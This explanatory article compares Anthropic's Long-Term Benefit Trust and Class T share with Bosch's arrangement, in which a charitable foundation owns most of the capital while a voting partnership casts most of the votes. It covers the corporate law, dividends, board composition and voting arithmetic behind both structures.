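# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the Bosch model of separating votes from ownership

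## What it means to separate votes from ownership

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust ("the trust") is a body of up to five people who choose most of the directors of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Robert Bosch GmbH, the German engineering group, has a similar, older arrangement. A buyer of shares normally gets both votes and a claim on the profits, but these two companies have separated them.

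Anthropic's trustees hold a single share, the Class T share, which earns nothing. It lets them elect four of the company's seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The trustees cannot vote on other shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its November 2026 stock-market listing. On those matters, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the vote, and investors who buy ordinary shares hold the rest.

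A charity, Robert Bosch Stiftung GmbH (the Bosch Foundation), owns 94% of Bosch's capital but casts no votes. Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG (the Bosch voting partnership) owns almost none of the capital but casts 93% of the votes, according to Bosch (2026). The founder's family casts the other 7%.

### From shares to boards to managers

A share's voting rights let its holder elect directors and decide certain company matters. Its economic rights are a claim on dividends and on the company's value. In the simplest company, every share carries one vote and an equal claim on the profit, so whoever has put in the most money has the most votes.

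Anthropic, like most large American companies, is incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, each share has one vote by default, but the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding charter, can provide otherwise. Under the code's *Stock and Dividends*, the charter can authorize classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers, and can vary their other rights as well.

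Shareholders use their votes to elect a board of directors, normally once a year. The board directs the business and appoints the chief executive, who hires everybody else. So a person who controls board seats controls the company indirectly.

If trustees who elect four of a company's seven directors think a new product is unsafe, they cannot order the chief executive or the directors to withdraw it. Directors make the business decisions, and they owe duties of loyalty and care to the company and its shareholders, as *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law, explains. The trustees can try to persuade the four directors they elected and, if that fails, replace them. The four new directors could then outvote the other three and, if necessary, dismiss the chief executive. This takes time, and it works only if the trustees learn of the product early enough.

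Separating votes from ownership also works only if nobody else can remove the directors the trustees elect. A share like Class T depends on a provision in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, which lets a charter give one class of stock the right to elect its own directors. Only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause.

Shareholders elect directors, and they and the board must both approve some major transactions, such as mergers. A shareholder can have a vote in elections but not on these transactions, which is roughly the trust's position.

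### The legal forms

Founders of technology companies usually separate votes from capital with multi-class shares, which come in two or more kinds that carry different numbers of votes. H2O's *DGCL Sec. 151*, a page of an open law casebook, gives Facebook, Google and Twitter as examples. Their founders received ten votes a share, and the public received one or none. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 41% had more than one class of stock, including 15 of the 31 technology companies. The share over the previous four and a half decades was about 10%. Big investors have opposed the practice for years, but the companies they most want to own are especially likely to use it.

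Multi-class shares generally leave control with people who still own a good part of the company. An industrial foundation, a form common in Denmark and Germany, gives control to an institution that has no owners. The Carl Zeiss Foundation, which Ernst Abbe set up in 1889, is the sole shareholder of the optics company Carl Zeiss and the glassmaker Schott. It has all the votes and all the profits, so the two are not separated, but neither company has a private owner. The Bosch Foundation differs in that it is legally a limited company with a charitable purpose and has given its votes away.

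A public benefit corporation changes the directors' duties but not the shares. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors may weigh the interests of employees or the public only as far as this serves the shareholders' financial interests, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). In a public benefit corporation, they must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) described Anthropic as set to become the most valuable company of this kind.

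The difference is clearest when someone wants to buy the company. Directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must seek the highest value reasonably available for shareholders, a rule called the Revlon duty. In 2026 a Delaware court held that this rule does not bind the directors of a public benefit corporation. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) reports that the court based its reasoning on the balancing requirement and called the standard of conduct "slightly different".

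Outsiders, though, can do very little to enforce the balance. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the members of the public the company is supposed to benefit. Only shareholders may sue over the balance, and they must own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Even then, a director is protected if the decision was informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve of it. Public benefit status is also not hard to drop. Cooley notes that since 2020 Delaware has no longer required a supermajority of shareholders for a company to convert into or out of it.

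Anthropic built the trust to fill this gap. When Anthropic explained the design in 2023, it started from the fact that only shareholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors. The public benefit form lets directors consider the public, but shareholders have no particular reason to insist that they do. Anthropic therefore created "a different kind of stockholder". This is why it gave the trust a share instead of setting up an advisory council or an ethics committee.

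The trust is legally a purpose trust, which means it has no beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can go to court if the trustees neglect them. The Delaware statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, makes a purpose trust valid even if its purpose is not charitable. To fill the beneficiaries' role, the trust's terms can appoint an "enforcer", and if they do not, the Court of Chancery (Delaware's business court) can. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped design the arrangement, describes the trust's purpose as mirroring the company's own.

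American lawyers use the term "voting trust" for a different arrangement, in which shareholders sign an agreement and transfer their shares to trustees, who vote them for as long as the agreement runs. The shareholders keep the dividends and remain the beneficial owners, and under the Delaware Code they still count as shareholders when they ask to inspect the company's books. Three siblings who have inherited a business might do this so that their shares are always voted as a block. According to H2O, such trusts are now rare because a contract between the shareholders gets the same result with less trouble.

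Anthropic's trust is not a voting trust in this sense. Anthropic amended its charter to create the Class T share for the trust alone to hold, so the share has no depositor who might later want it back. It also pays no dividends that the trustees could pass on.

Bosch is closer to a voting trust, since the Bosch Foundation gave up votes and kept its dividends. But the foundation also kept its shares, whereas depositors in a voting trust hand theirs over. The voting partnership's task also differs from voting shares on behalf of their owners. Bosch describes it as safeguarding the company's long-term existence and in particular its financial independence.

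### Votes beside capital

A simple way to compare all these arrangements is to set a holder's percentage of the votes beside that holder's percentage of the capital.

In a company with 100 shares, the founder might hold 30 and outside investors 70. If each share carries one vote, the founder has 30% of both the votes and the capital, and the investors have 70% of both.

Now the company gives the founder's shares ten votes each. The founder casts 30 × 10 = 300 votes and the investors cast 70, so the founder has 300/370, or 81%, of the votes with the same 30% of the capital. This is more than the founder needs for a majority. If the founder sold 20 shares, and these reverted to one vote each on sale, the remaining ten would carry 100 votes against 90 for all the other shares.

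Suppose instead that the company takes the votes away from all 100 shares and issues one extra share to a group of trustees. That share carries 100% of the votes and no claim on profits. In a milder version, the trustees' share elects only four of the seven directors, and the ordinary shares keep one vote each on everything else.

| Arrangement (% of votes / % of capital) | Founder | Investors | Trustees |
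|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 30 / 30 | 70 / 70 | none |
| Ten votes per founder's share | 81 / 30 | 19 / 70 | none |
| One extra share with all the votes | 0 / 30 | 0 / 70 | 100 / 0 |
| One extra share that elects four of seven directors: those four seats | 0 / 30 | 0 / 70 | 100 / 0 |
| The same company: all other matters | 30 / 30 | 70 / 70 | 0 / 0 |

The milder version takes up two rows because, when different people vote on different matters, a holder's percentage of the votes depends on the matter. Anyone who applies the measure to Anthropic has to specify which matter each time.

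It is also better to report the shares of votes and capital separately than as a ratio, because the ratio is undefined for trustees who hold no capital. The Bosch family kept around 7% of the votes and 0.001% of the capital, a ratio of about 7,000 (Robert Bosch Stiftung, 2020).

The legal holder of the votes may not be the person whose financial stake matters. At Anthropic, the co-founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no ownership stake, but each co-founder separately owns about 240 million ordinary shares, Lichtenberg reports. The company's lack of a stake therefore badly understates what the co-founders have to lose.

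### The case for the split and the case against

Founders who separate votes from capital often want to protect a purpose that shareholders might trade away. Anthropic described this in terms of externalities, the costs and benefits of a deal for people who took no part in it. The general public, unlike customers, workers and suppliers, cannot bargain with a company over price and terms, and Anthropic expected AI's effects on the public to be unusually large, from national security risks to great gains in health. Shareholders' interests become a worse guide to a decision as more of its consequences fall on outsiders. The Oregon State Bar (2025), in a report on trusts that own businesses, argues more modestly that people who do not gain directly from higher profits can consider the company's long-term health and its employees when they make decisions.

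At Bosch, the split also protects the charity. The Bosch Foundation's charitable status bars it from engaging in business. Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* quotes Hans L. Merkle, who ran the company in 1972, as saying that the foundation can serve the common good without calling the company's business practices into question.

Separating votes from ownership also protects a company against a takeover. A hostile buyer gains control by acquiring enough shares to elect a new board, but cannot do so at any price if the deciding votes are attached to shares that are not for sale. This also protects against milder pressure, such as from a fund that wants larger dividends and less research. Bosch says its structure makes long-term planning and heavy upfront investment possible. Anthropic's founders may have had similar worries. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power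 for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cites sources who say the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

However, extra votes for founders do not settle who will control a company after the founders are gone. Robert Bosch opened his workshop in 1886 and died in 1942. Heirs may sell, quarrel, or have no interest in the business. A body that keeps finding new members can hold votes indefinitely. Anthropic has both arrangements. The co-founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their holding company for 90 days, while the trust's share, as Lichtenberg notes, has no expiry date.

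The standard objection is that people who bear no loss may decide carelessly. If a bad decision wipes €1 million off the value of the imaginary company, the founder loses €300,000 and the investors lose €700,000. A founder with ten votes a share can impose that decision on the investors but shares in the loss. Trustees who hold all the votes and none of the ownership lose nothing. They might indulge a pet project, skip the reading, or defer to managers who know the business better. Companies commonly pay directors in shares to prevent this. The investors cannot vote the trustees out, but they can pay less for the shares in the first place. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might do so merely because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation.

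Defenders of the split rightly reply that shareholders do not bear all the losses from their decisions either. If a company's product causes a disaster, its shareholders can lose what they invested, but the victims, who had no vote, may lose far more. Trustees without a stake gain nothing from rushing such a product to market. But lacking that bad motive does not give them a reason to put time into board papers or challenge a popular chief executive. For that, a company has to rely on their sense of duty, their reputation and whoever can hold them to account.

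Ritter found that technology companies with several share classes did better than comparable stocks in their first three years after listing, while those with a single class did slightly worse. This is weak evidence about trustees with no money at stake, because the founders who control companies with several share classes usually have fortunes at stake.

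## How Bosch divides votes and capital

Robert Bosch wanted both his company and his charitable work to outlast him, which Robert Bosch Stiftung (2026) calls his dual mandate. The two aims compete for the same money, since in a bad year a company wants to keep cash that a hospital depends on. Since 1964, a separate body has looked after each aim.

### From the will to the settlement of 1964

In 1921 Bosch set up Vermögensverwaltung Bosch GmbH to manage his assets. The company was renamed Robert Bosch Stiftung (the Bosch Foundation) in 1969, and it predates the division of votes and capital that it is now part of. The foundation dates its history from 1964, when it received its shares in the business. In 1937 Bosch also converted the business from a stock corporation into a GmbH, the German form of private limited company. This mattered later because German law gives a GmbH far more freedom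 than a stock corporation in how it allocates votes.

Robert Bosch died in March 1942. His will outlined three possible ownership structures and his executors chose among them, according to stewards.gr, a website that promotes this kind of ownership. The executors, guided by aims Bosch had set, took until 1964 to put the structure in place. The asset-management company then acquired most of the shares from Bosch's heirs, who had owned the whole business, and passed the votes to a separate body, the forerunner of today's voting partnership.

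The family kept a minority stake for another 56 years. In December 2020 it gave up almost all of that stake, according to Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Bosch Family Restructures Stake in Robert Bosch GmbH* (2020). It kept only the tiny holding that carries its votes. Of the family's 7.4% of the capital, about 5.4 percentage points went to ERBO II GmbH, a non-profit company founded by the family. The other 2 went to the Gänsheide-Stiftung, a small charitable fund that the Bosch Foundation administers.

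This last step affected control more than its size suggests. Before 2020 the family's votes roughly matched its capital, so at least one group of voters lost money when the company did badly. The descendants now hold votes with almost no capital, as the partnership does, so nobody who votes at Bosch has more than a trivial claim on its profits through the shares they vote.

### Who holds what today

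Bosch's *Corporate profile 2026* (2026) gives the current holdings. The figure for the descendants' capital comes from the 2020 announcement.

| Holder | Capital | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Bosch Foundation | about 94% | none |
| ERBO II GmbH | about 5% | none |
| Robert Bosch GmbH itself | about 1% | none |
| Bosch voting partnership | 0.01% | about 93% |
| Founder's descendants | 0.001% | about 7% |

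Bosch's share capital, excluding shares the company holds in itself, has a face value of €1.19 billion, which puts the face value of the partnership's holding at about €120,000 and the descendants' at about €12,000. Together these two holdings carry all the votes in a group with 413,000 employees and annual sales of €91 billion.

The foundation's audited accounts, Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Jahresabschluss und Lagebericht 31. Dezember 2025*, list its stake as 91.993% rather than 94%. The difference is almost exactly the 2% that belongs to the Gänsheide-Stiftung, whose assets the foundation books separately from its own.

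### Where one year's profit went

The Bosch group made €1.3 billion after tax in 2024. Bosch paid its shareholders a dividend of €186 million for that year, about 14% of the profit, and kept the other €1.1 billion or so in the business.

The Bosch Foundation received €166.1 million of the dividend in 2025 and another €51.4 million from a securities fund. It spent about €195 million on charitable work, including €124 million on health, €38 million on global issues such as migration, peace and climate change, and €19 million on education. The foundation owns a hospital and several research institutes in Stuttgart.

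In *Developing forward* (2026), Stefan Hartung and Markus Forschner, then Bosch's chief executive and finance chief, told the press that the group had lost €0.4 billion after tax in 2025, largely because of €2.7 billion in restructuring costs. The dividend to the charity nevertheless rose by more than half.

| Financial year | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Group result after tax | €1.3 billion | −€0.4 billion |
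| Total dividend | €186 million | €289 million |
| Bosch Foundation's part | €166 million | €258 million |
| Foundation's part in % | 89% | 89% |

A German company pays dividends out of the parent company's own accounts, so a loss in the group's accounts does not rule out a dividend. The parent, Robert Bosch GmbH, earned €735 million in 2024 and had equity of €32.7 billion at year-end. The 2024 dividend was 25% of the parent's profit.

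The foundation had also expected the increase, since the €258 million was within €0.3 million of the amount in its 2026 budget. It runs a hospital, so it needs predictable income. It is less clear how employees saw the higher payment in a year when the group's workforce fell by about 5,100.

Bosch evidently does not divide its dividend strictly by capital. In both years the foundation received 89% of the dividend, less than its share of the capital. The Gänsheide-Stiftung's 2% stake earned only €541,000 in 2025, or 0.3% of the dividend. ERBO II, the only other large outside holder, presumably receives most of the rest, and since it is also a non-profit company, hardly any of the dividend reaches a private owner.

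Still, the charity gets a modest amount compared with what stays in the company. Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Jahresbericht 2024* (2025) reports total charitable spending of more than €2.5 billion since 1964. Bosch spent more than three times that on research and development in 2025 alone. With votes to match its 94% stake, the foundation could have asked for larger dividends. It is not clear that it should have, since the retained money paid for the growth that now supports the dividend.

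### How one resolution passes

The dividend decision illustrates the structure well because the foundation has the most to gain or lose from it but no say in it.

Bosch's managers draw up the annual accounts, and the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the managers, examines the accounts. The shareholders then decide what to do with the profit. Under the GmbH Act, Germany's law on private limited companies, they decide by a majority of the votes cast.

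The partnership must first decide its own position. A Bosch company page published with its 2024 figures lists ten partners. Two, Stefan Asenkerschbaumer and Eberhard Veit, are general partners. The other eight are limited partners, including Christof Bosch, who speaks for the family, and Peter Spuhler, the main owner of the Swiss train maker Stadler Rail. Current partners choose new ones. Under German law, a general partner acts for a limited partnership, so a general partner would cast the partnership's votes at the shareholders' meeting.

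The partnership casts its 93% of the votes as a single block, so a resolution it supports would pass by 93 to 7 even if every descendant of Robert Bosch voted against it. The foundation has to accept the result, but it can attend the meeting, ask questions and ask to see the company's books, because a shareholder in a GmbH keeps those rights even without a vote.

If the partnership halved the 2025 dividend, the foundation would lose €129 million. The ten partners would together lose less than €15,000, assuming the partnership's 0.01% of the capital earned a proportional dividend. By design, the partners have almost no money of their own at stake, whether the dividend is cut or raised.

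Two of the ten partners, Hartung and his deputy Christian Fischer, were less detached than the others because they were running the company at the time. A chief executive usually prefers to keep profits in the business, where they pay for factories and acquisitions and cushion bad years. The structure keeps the charity out of the company's decisions but still lets managers take part in the shareholders' decisions. The two cannot carry a vote by themselves, but they know far more about the business than most of the other partners.

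The partners use the same 93% of the votes to decide everything else that comes before the shareholders. They approve the accounts, elect the shareholders' side of the supervisory board and vote on changes to the articles of association, the company's founding rules. The GmbH Act also lets shareholders give the managers binding instructions by resolution, so the partners could in principle order them to keep a factory open, subject to any limits in the articles. This power is more direct and covers a wider range of matters than that of Anthropic's trustees, who can only replace the directors they elected and wait for the new ones to act.

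### Why German law permits the split

By default, a share in a GmbH carries one vote for each euro of its face value, and profits follow the same proportions. But most of the GmbH Act's rules on relations between shareholders apply only if the company's articles don't set their own. The articles can give one share many votes and another none, and they can divide profits in different proportions from capital. The reasoning is that a GmbH usually has few members, who know each other and can look after themselves when they negotiate.

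Bosch could not have done this as a stock corporation, the form it gave up in 1937. German stock corporations can issue non-voting shares for at most half of their capital, whereas 94% of Bosch's capital belongs to a holder without votes. They also could not freely issue shares with extra votes. The law restricted these for decades, banned new ones in 1998, and since the end of 2023 has allowed at most ten votes a share. Even that would not be nearly enough. If a holder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the holder needs a fraction *x* of the capital such that

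10*x* / (10*x* + 1 − *x*) = 0.93,

which gives *x* = 0.57. The partnership would have to own 57% of Bosch to cast 93% of the votes. It has 0.01%.

In return for this freedom, a GmbH cannot list its shares on a stock exchange.

The company's articles, in a version dated 22 April 1998, make the foundation's shares non-voting, as the foundation's accounts record. The votes are attached to the partnership's own share. The foundation says that it transferred its voting rights to the partnership, but this change goes further than a transfer. German courts do not let a shareholder assign the vote to somebody else and keep the rest of the share, because they regard the vote as inseparable from membership in the company.

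This matters if the two bodies come into conflict. A shareholder who has given someone a proxy can normally revoke it. The Bosch Foundation has no proxy to revoke, and to gain voting rights it would need a change to the articles, on which it cannot vote.

### What charity and tax law had to do with it

As a charity, the Bosch Foundation is largely exempt from income tax. The German tax authorities normally treat a charity's shareholdings as asset management, which is tax-free. But if the charity has a decisive influence on the running of the company, the shareholding counts as a commercial operation, and its income can become taxable. The foundation owns 94% of an industrial group, so it has a good reason to stay away from management. Having no votes puts it in a very strong position to show that it does.

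But the law does not require a charity to give up its votes. The Körber-Stiftung, a charitable foundation in Hamburg, owns all of the engineering group Körber and has kept its votes, though such a foundation has to be careful how it uses them. Bosch's executors chose the more cautious solution of separating the votes from the charity. This also suited the founder's other aim, since people who run a charity are not necessarily the right people to oversee a maker of brakes and semiconductors.

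Tax probably also made transferring the capital more attractive. Germany exempts gifts and bequests to charities from inheritance and gift tax, while a family that keeps a large company faces the tax each time a generation dies, although there are generous reliefs for businesses. It is hard to tell how much this influenced the executors or the heirs. Robert Bosch Stiftung does not mention tax savings in its explanation of the arrangement.

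German charity law also generally requires a charity to spend its income within two years after the year it receives it, apart from limited reserves. The Bosch Foundation put €30 million into its free reserve in 2025. It cannot save dividends for decades and then use them to rescue the company. Since Bosch cannot get back most of the money it pays out, a partnership whose task is to protect the company's financial independence has a strong reason to keep dividends low.

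### The employees' half of the supervisory board

The partnership holds 93% of the votes but chooses only half of the supervisory board. Employees elect the other half, as the Co-Determination Act of 1976 requires for any German company of this kind with more than 2,000 employees in the country. Bosch employs about 123,000 people in Germany, and companies with more than 20,000 have a board of 20 members, ten from each side.

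The ten employee members must include one senior manager and three trade union representatives, who at Bosch come from IG Metall, the metalworkers' union. Most of the others chair works councils in places such as Bamberg and Homburg. These councils are elected to represent staff at a plant or division. The voting partnership largely fills the shareholder side with its own partners, who held at least five of the ten seats.

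The act gives the shareholder side a slight advantage. If a vote ends in a tie, the board votes again, and if that vote also ties, the chair has two votes. The board elects its chair by a two-thirds majority, but if no candidate reaches that, the shareholder side picks the chair alone. The shareholder side can therefore win any ordinary vote by 11 to 10, but only if it is united, because the chair's second vote counts only after a tie. If all ten employee representatives oppose a motion, it fails by 9 votes to 10 when one shareholder representative abstains, and by 9 to 11 when one votes with them.

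In a co-determined company the supervisory board, not the shareholders, appoints the chief executive and other managers. On the first ballot a candidate needs two-thirds of the members, which at Bosch means 14 of 20, so at least four employee representatives have to agree. If the candidate falls short, a committee with members from both sides tries to find a compromise. After that a simple majority of the members is enough, and the chair's second vote counts only in a final ballot. The shareholder side can eventually appoint its candidate over the employees' opposition, but only after publicly failing to win the first ballot, and the new chief executive would then start work with half the board opposed.

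ntv's *Bosch-Chef Hartung tritt überraschend zurück* (2026) reported that Hartung resigned unexpectedly in June 2026, during large job cuts. Fischer succeeded him, according to Industriemagazin's *Bosch gegen sich selbst*. Under these rules, the partnership could not appoint Fischer on its own, although he was one of its partners.

Co-determination was not part of Robert Bosch's plan, since the act was passed 34 years after his death, and it would apply to Bosch whoever owned the company. It covers only the supervisory board. Employees have no vote at the shareholders' meeting, so they do not decide on the dividend and cannot stop the partnership from using the meeting to instruct management.

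Anthropic's trust and Bosch's partnership are more similar in their power over the board than their percentages of the vote suggest. The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, a majority, and employees elect none. The partnership elects ten of Bosch's 20 and relies on the chair to break ties. The trust therefore has the stronger position on the board, but the partnership is stronger everywhere else because it also controls the shareholders' meeting.

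### Mahle, a neighbour with the same split

Mahle, a car parts maker also based in Stuttgart, had sales of €11.7 billion in 2024 and 67,700 employees. In December 1964, the year of the settlement at Bosch, its founders Hermann and Ernst Mahle gave 99.9% of their shares to a new charitable company, the MAHLE Foundation. The remaining 0.1% and the sole voting right went to a body called MABEG, according to MAHLE Foundation's *The foundation*. MABEG began as a limited company and is now a registered association. Mahle's management treats it as the owner in practice. In a speech at the company's 2026 press conference, management thanked MABEG as its "Gesellschaftergremium", or shareholder body (MAHLE, 2026).

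The brothers had come to the idea through lectures they attended in Stuttgart in 1919 by Rudolf Steiner, the founder of the spiritual movement anthroposophy. Steiner wanted to end the conflict between capital and labour by changing who owned factories, but he opposed handing them to the state. The brothers also had practical reasons. They wanted to stop the company from being passed on by inheritance, and they wanted a moderate but stable dividend that left most of the profit available for investment.

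Several features of Bosch's arrangement therefore do not depend on Robert Bosch's will or on his family. Mahle also has a charity without votes, a tiny shareholding with all the voting power, and a preference for keeping profits in the company. Its vote-holder is an association, so the partnership form is not essential either. But Mahle is a weak test of whether the model would work elsewhere, because the two companies adopted it in the same city, year and industry, and under the same GmbH law.

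The Mahle brothers made the transfer themselves and lived to see how it worked, whereas Robert Bosch's executors had to interpret his wishes after his death and reach a settlement with his heirs. That may help explain the most distinctive feature of the Bosch arrangement, the family's 7% of the votes. MABEG is the only voter at Mahle, but Bosch's descendants can question the partnership's plans and vote against them at every shareholders' meeting, although they cannot defeat an ordinary resolution.

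## What the Class T share can and cannot decide

At Bosch, one body casts 93% of the votes on every matter put to shareholders, and at Mahle one body casts all of them. Anthropic has divided the votes by subject. The trust fills four of the seven board seats through its Class T share, and the co-founders hold a majority of the votes on everything else through their Class F share.

Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, rightly warns that these two powers are not percentages of the same vote, so they cannot be added together. The trust's right to fill four of the seven board seats does not give it four-sevenths of the vote on a merger, and the founders' 50.1% does not count when the trust fills its seats. Together, the two bodies can elect the whole board.

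### The five classes of share

The trust used to hold 1,000 Class T shares. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic combined them into one in September 2026. The change did not affect the trust's power, because the trust held the whole class before and after. The registration statement Anthropic filed the next month sets out five classes of shares in all.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
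| A | Public investors, the co-founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share on general matters, together 49.9% | Full |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| F | The co-founders' Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes the four Class T directors | None |
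| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Classes F, T and E exist only to carry votes. Class N has no general vote, which puts its holders in much the same position as the Bosch Foundation, with a large claim on the profits and no say at the shareholders' meeting. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Anthropic has put about another 5%, also in Class N, into a fund for charitable purposes. About a third of the capital therefore has no general vote.

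Class N shares can regain their votes, though. A share generally turns into Class A when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so if Amazon sold its stake to pension funds, the funds could vote. But they would share the same 49.9% with all other Class A holders, so their votes would reduce other investors' voting power and leave the founders' unchanged.

The employees' Class E shares matter mainly in disputes, for example if the board's nominating committee objects to the trust's choice for one of its four seats.

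### How the founders' share keeps its majority

Shares with ten votes each lose weight whenever the company issues more ordinary shares. The Class F share avoids this because it has no fixed number of votes. The number rises and falls so that it always equals 50.1% of the total. If the Class A shares carry *A* votes and the Class F share carries *F*, then

*F* / (*F* + *A*) = 0.501,

which gives *F* = 1.004*A*. With 10 billion Class A shares in existence, the single Class F share would carry about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic sold another billion Class A shares, it would carry 11.04 billion. The public offering was about that large, since Anthropic and a few existing shareholders sold some $81 billion of stock at $83 a share. The offering reduced the founders' part of the capital but left their part of the vote where it was.

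Lichtenberg reports that a co-founder also keeps a say over the Class F share even after parting with 98% of his or her own stock. For someone with 240 million shares, the remaining 2% would be 4.8 million, worth about $400 million at the offer price. That is still a lot of money to lose, but it is a tiny part of the company.

The Founder LLC's first members are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, who is president and chairs the board; and their five co-founders, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them directs the share, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story on a draft of the filing. So any four of the seven can decide the general vote. The Amodeis need two of the others to agree with them, whereas in some founder-led companies one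 person holds the deciding votes.

If no majority of the founders can agree, the Class F share's vote splits in the same proportion as the Class A vote, so the ordinary shareholders decide as they would if the Class F share did not exist. For example, if Class A holders split 70 to 30 in favour of a proposal, the Class F share's 50.1% of the vote divides into 35.07% for and 15.03% against. The Class A shares add 34.93% for and 14.97% against, which brings the total to 70 to 30.

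Deadlocks will probably be rare, because seven founders who all vote yes or no cannot tie. One could happen only if a founder abstains, if the founders choose between three or more options, or if one leaves and the remaining six split three against three.

### A resolution that every ordinary shareholder supports

Suppose an investor proposes that Anthropic publish more about its dealings with governments. Every Class A holder votes in favour, and the founders direct that the Class F share be voted against it. The resolution fails by 49.9% to 50.1%.

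In practice the margin would be wider, because the co-founders also own Class A shares and would be very unlikely to vote them against themselves. The charitable fund received 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, so the total is about 17 billion. If a third of these are Class N, about 11 billion are Class A. The co-founders' combined 1.7 billion would be about 15% of Class A and would carry another 7% of the general vote. On this rough estimate, a resolution that every other Class A holder supported would lose by about 43% to 57%.

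Small investors often don't vote, which helps the founders further. If the holders of only 70% of the Class A shares voted, the Class F share alone would be 59% of the votes cast. The filing states that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

The trustees could not get the resolution passed either. They could tell the founders they support it, but the Class T share adds no votes to the 49.9%.

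By the same arithmetic, the founders can elect whomever they like to the three board seats outside the trust's control. The draft that Reuters saw named Dario and Daniela Amodei for two of them and left the third open.

### Four directors against three

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a new model, but the four Class T directors think it needs three more months of testing. The other three directors disagree, so the board votes four to three for a delay.

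The founders' 50.1% does not help them here, since shareholders do not vote on product releases. The trust controls the company in the sense that the chief executive can argue with the decision but has to carry it out, and the same four directors could dismiss him if he refused.

However, the trustees may have had nothing to do with the vote, since they cannot give the directors orders. The four directors might have split two and two, and the board would then have voted five to two to release the model on schedule. A majority of one is also lost if a single director is too ill to vote, is persuaded by the managers, or is barred from voting by a conflict of interest.

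The trust also needs all four of its board seats filled to outvote the other three directors. In early October 2026 it had filled only three, with Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The fourth had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. With three directors on each side, a vote could tie, and loops found that the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Dario Amodei and two allies could therefore have outvoted all the directors the trust had elected.

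Anthropic's previous charter gave management the casting vote in a tie, the opposite of Bosch's rule, under which the chair's second vote favours the shareholder side. Anthropic adopted a new charter for the listing, so its rule on ties may have changed.

Some decisions need approval from both the board and the shareholders. If another technology company offered to buy Anthropic, four directors could reject the merger before the shareholders voted on it. If the board accepted, the founders could still vote it down. Most changes to the charter also need both, because Delaware law requires the board to propose them and the shareholders to approve them. The trust's directors and the founders can therefore each block such a change.

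### Advance notice

Trustees who do not sit on the board need some way to learn what the company is planning. According to loops, the September charter required Anthropic to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else or transferring a majority of the company's shares. This was probably meant to give the trust time to act through its directors.

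Being notified of a decision does not give the trustees the power to block it. Suppose Anthropic agrees to give another company a copy of its most powerful model, and the trustees learn of this and ask the directors they elected to stop the deal. If the directors refuse, the trust would have to replace them before the deal goes through. Formally replacing them could be quick, because Delaware law lets shareholders act in writing without a meeting unless the charter forbids it, and the trust is the only shareholder in its class.

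Finding new directors is the slow part, because candidates would have to be willing to join the board of one of the world's most valuable companies in the middle of a fight, and able to understand the deal well enough to vote on it. A few days' notice would not be enough unless the trustees already had a list of candidates.

Both examples in loops concern transfers, not the release of a new model to customers, which is the decision outsiders most often imagine the trust making.

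### Whether the trust can "block" decisions

Four days before Anthropic made its filing public, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal story, said the trust could fill the board and block important decisions. According to Popular AI, the filing states that neither the trust nor its trustees have authority over daily management or set the company's strategy. Their influence comes from choosing directors and giving advice.

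The two descriptions are compatible if "block" means that the trust can install directors who will vote no. Given enough time, it can do that for anything the board votes on. But the Class T share gives the trustees no veto. A product launch does not need their approval, and if they object, it goes ahead unless the board stops it.

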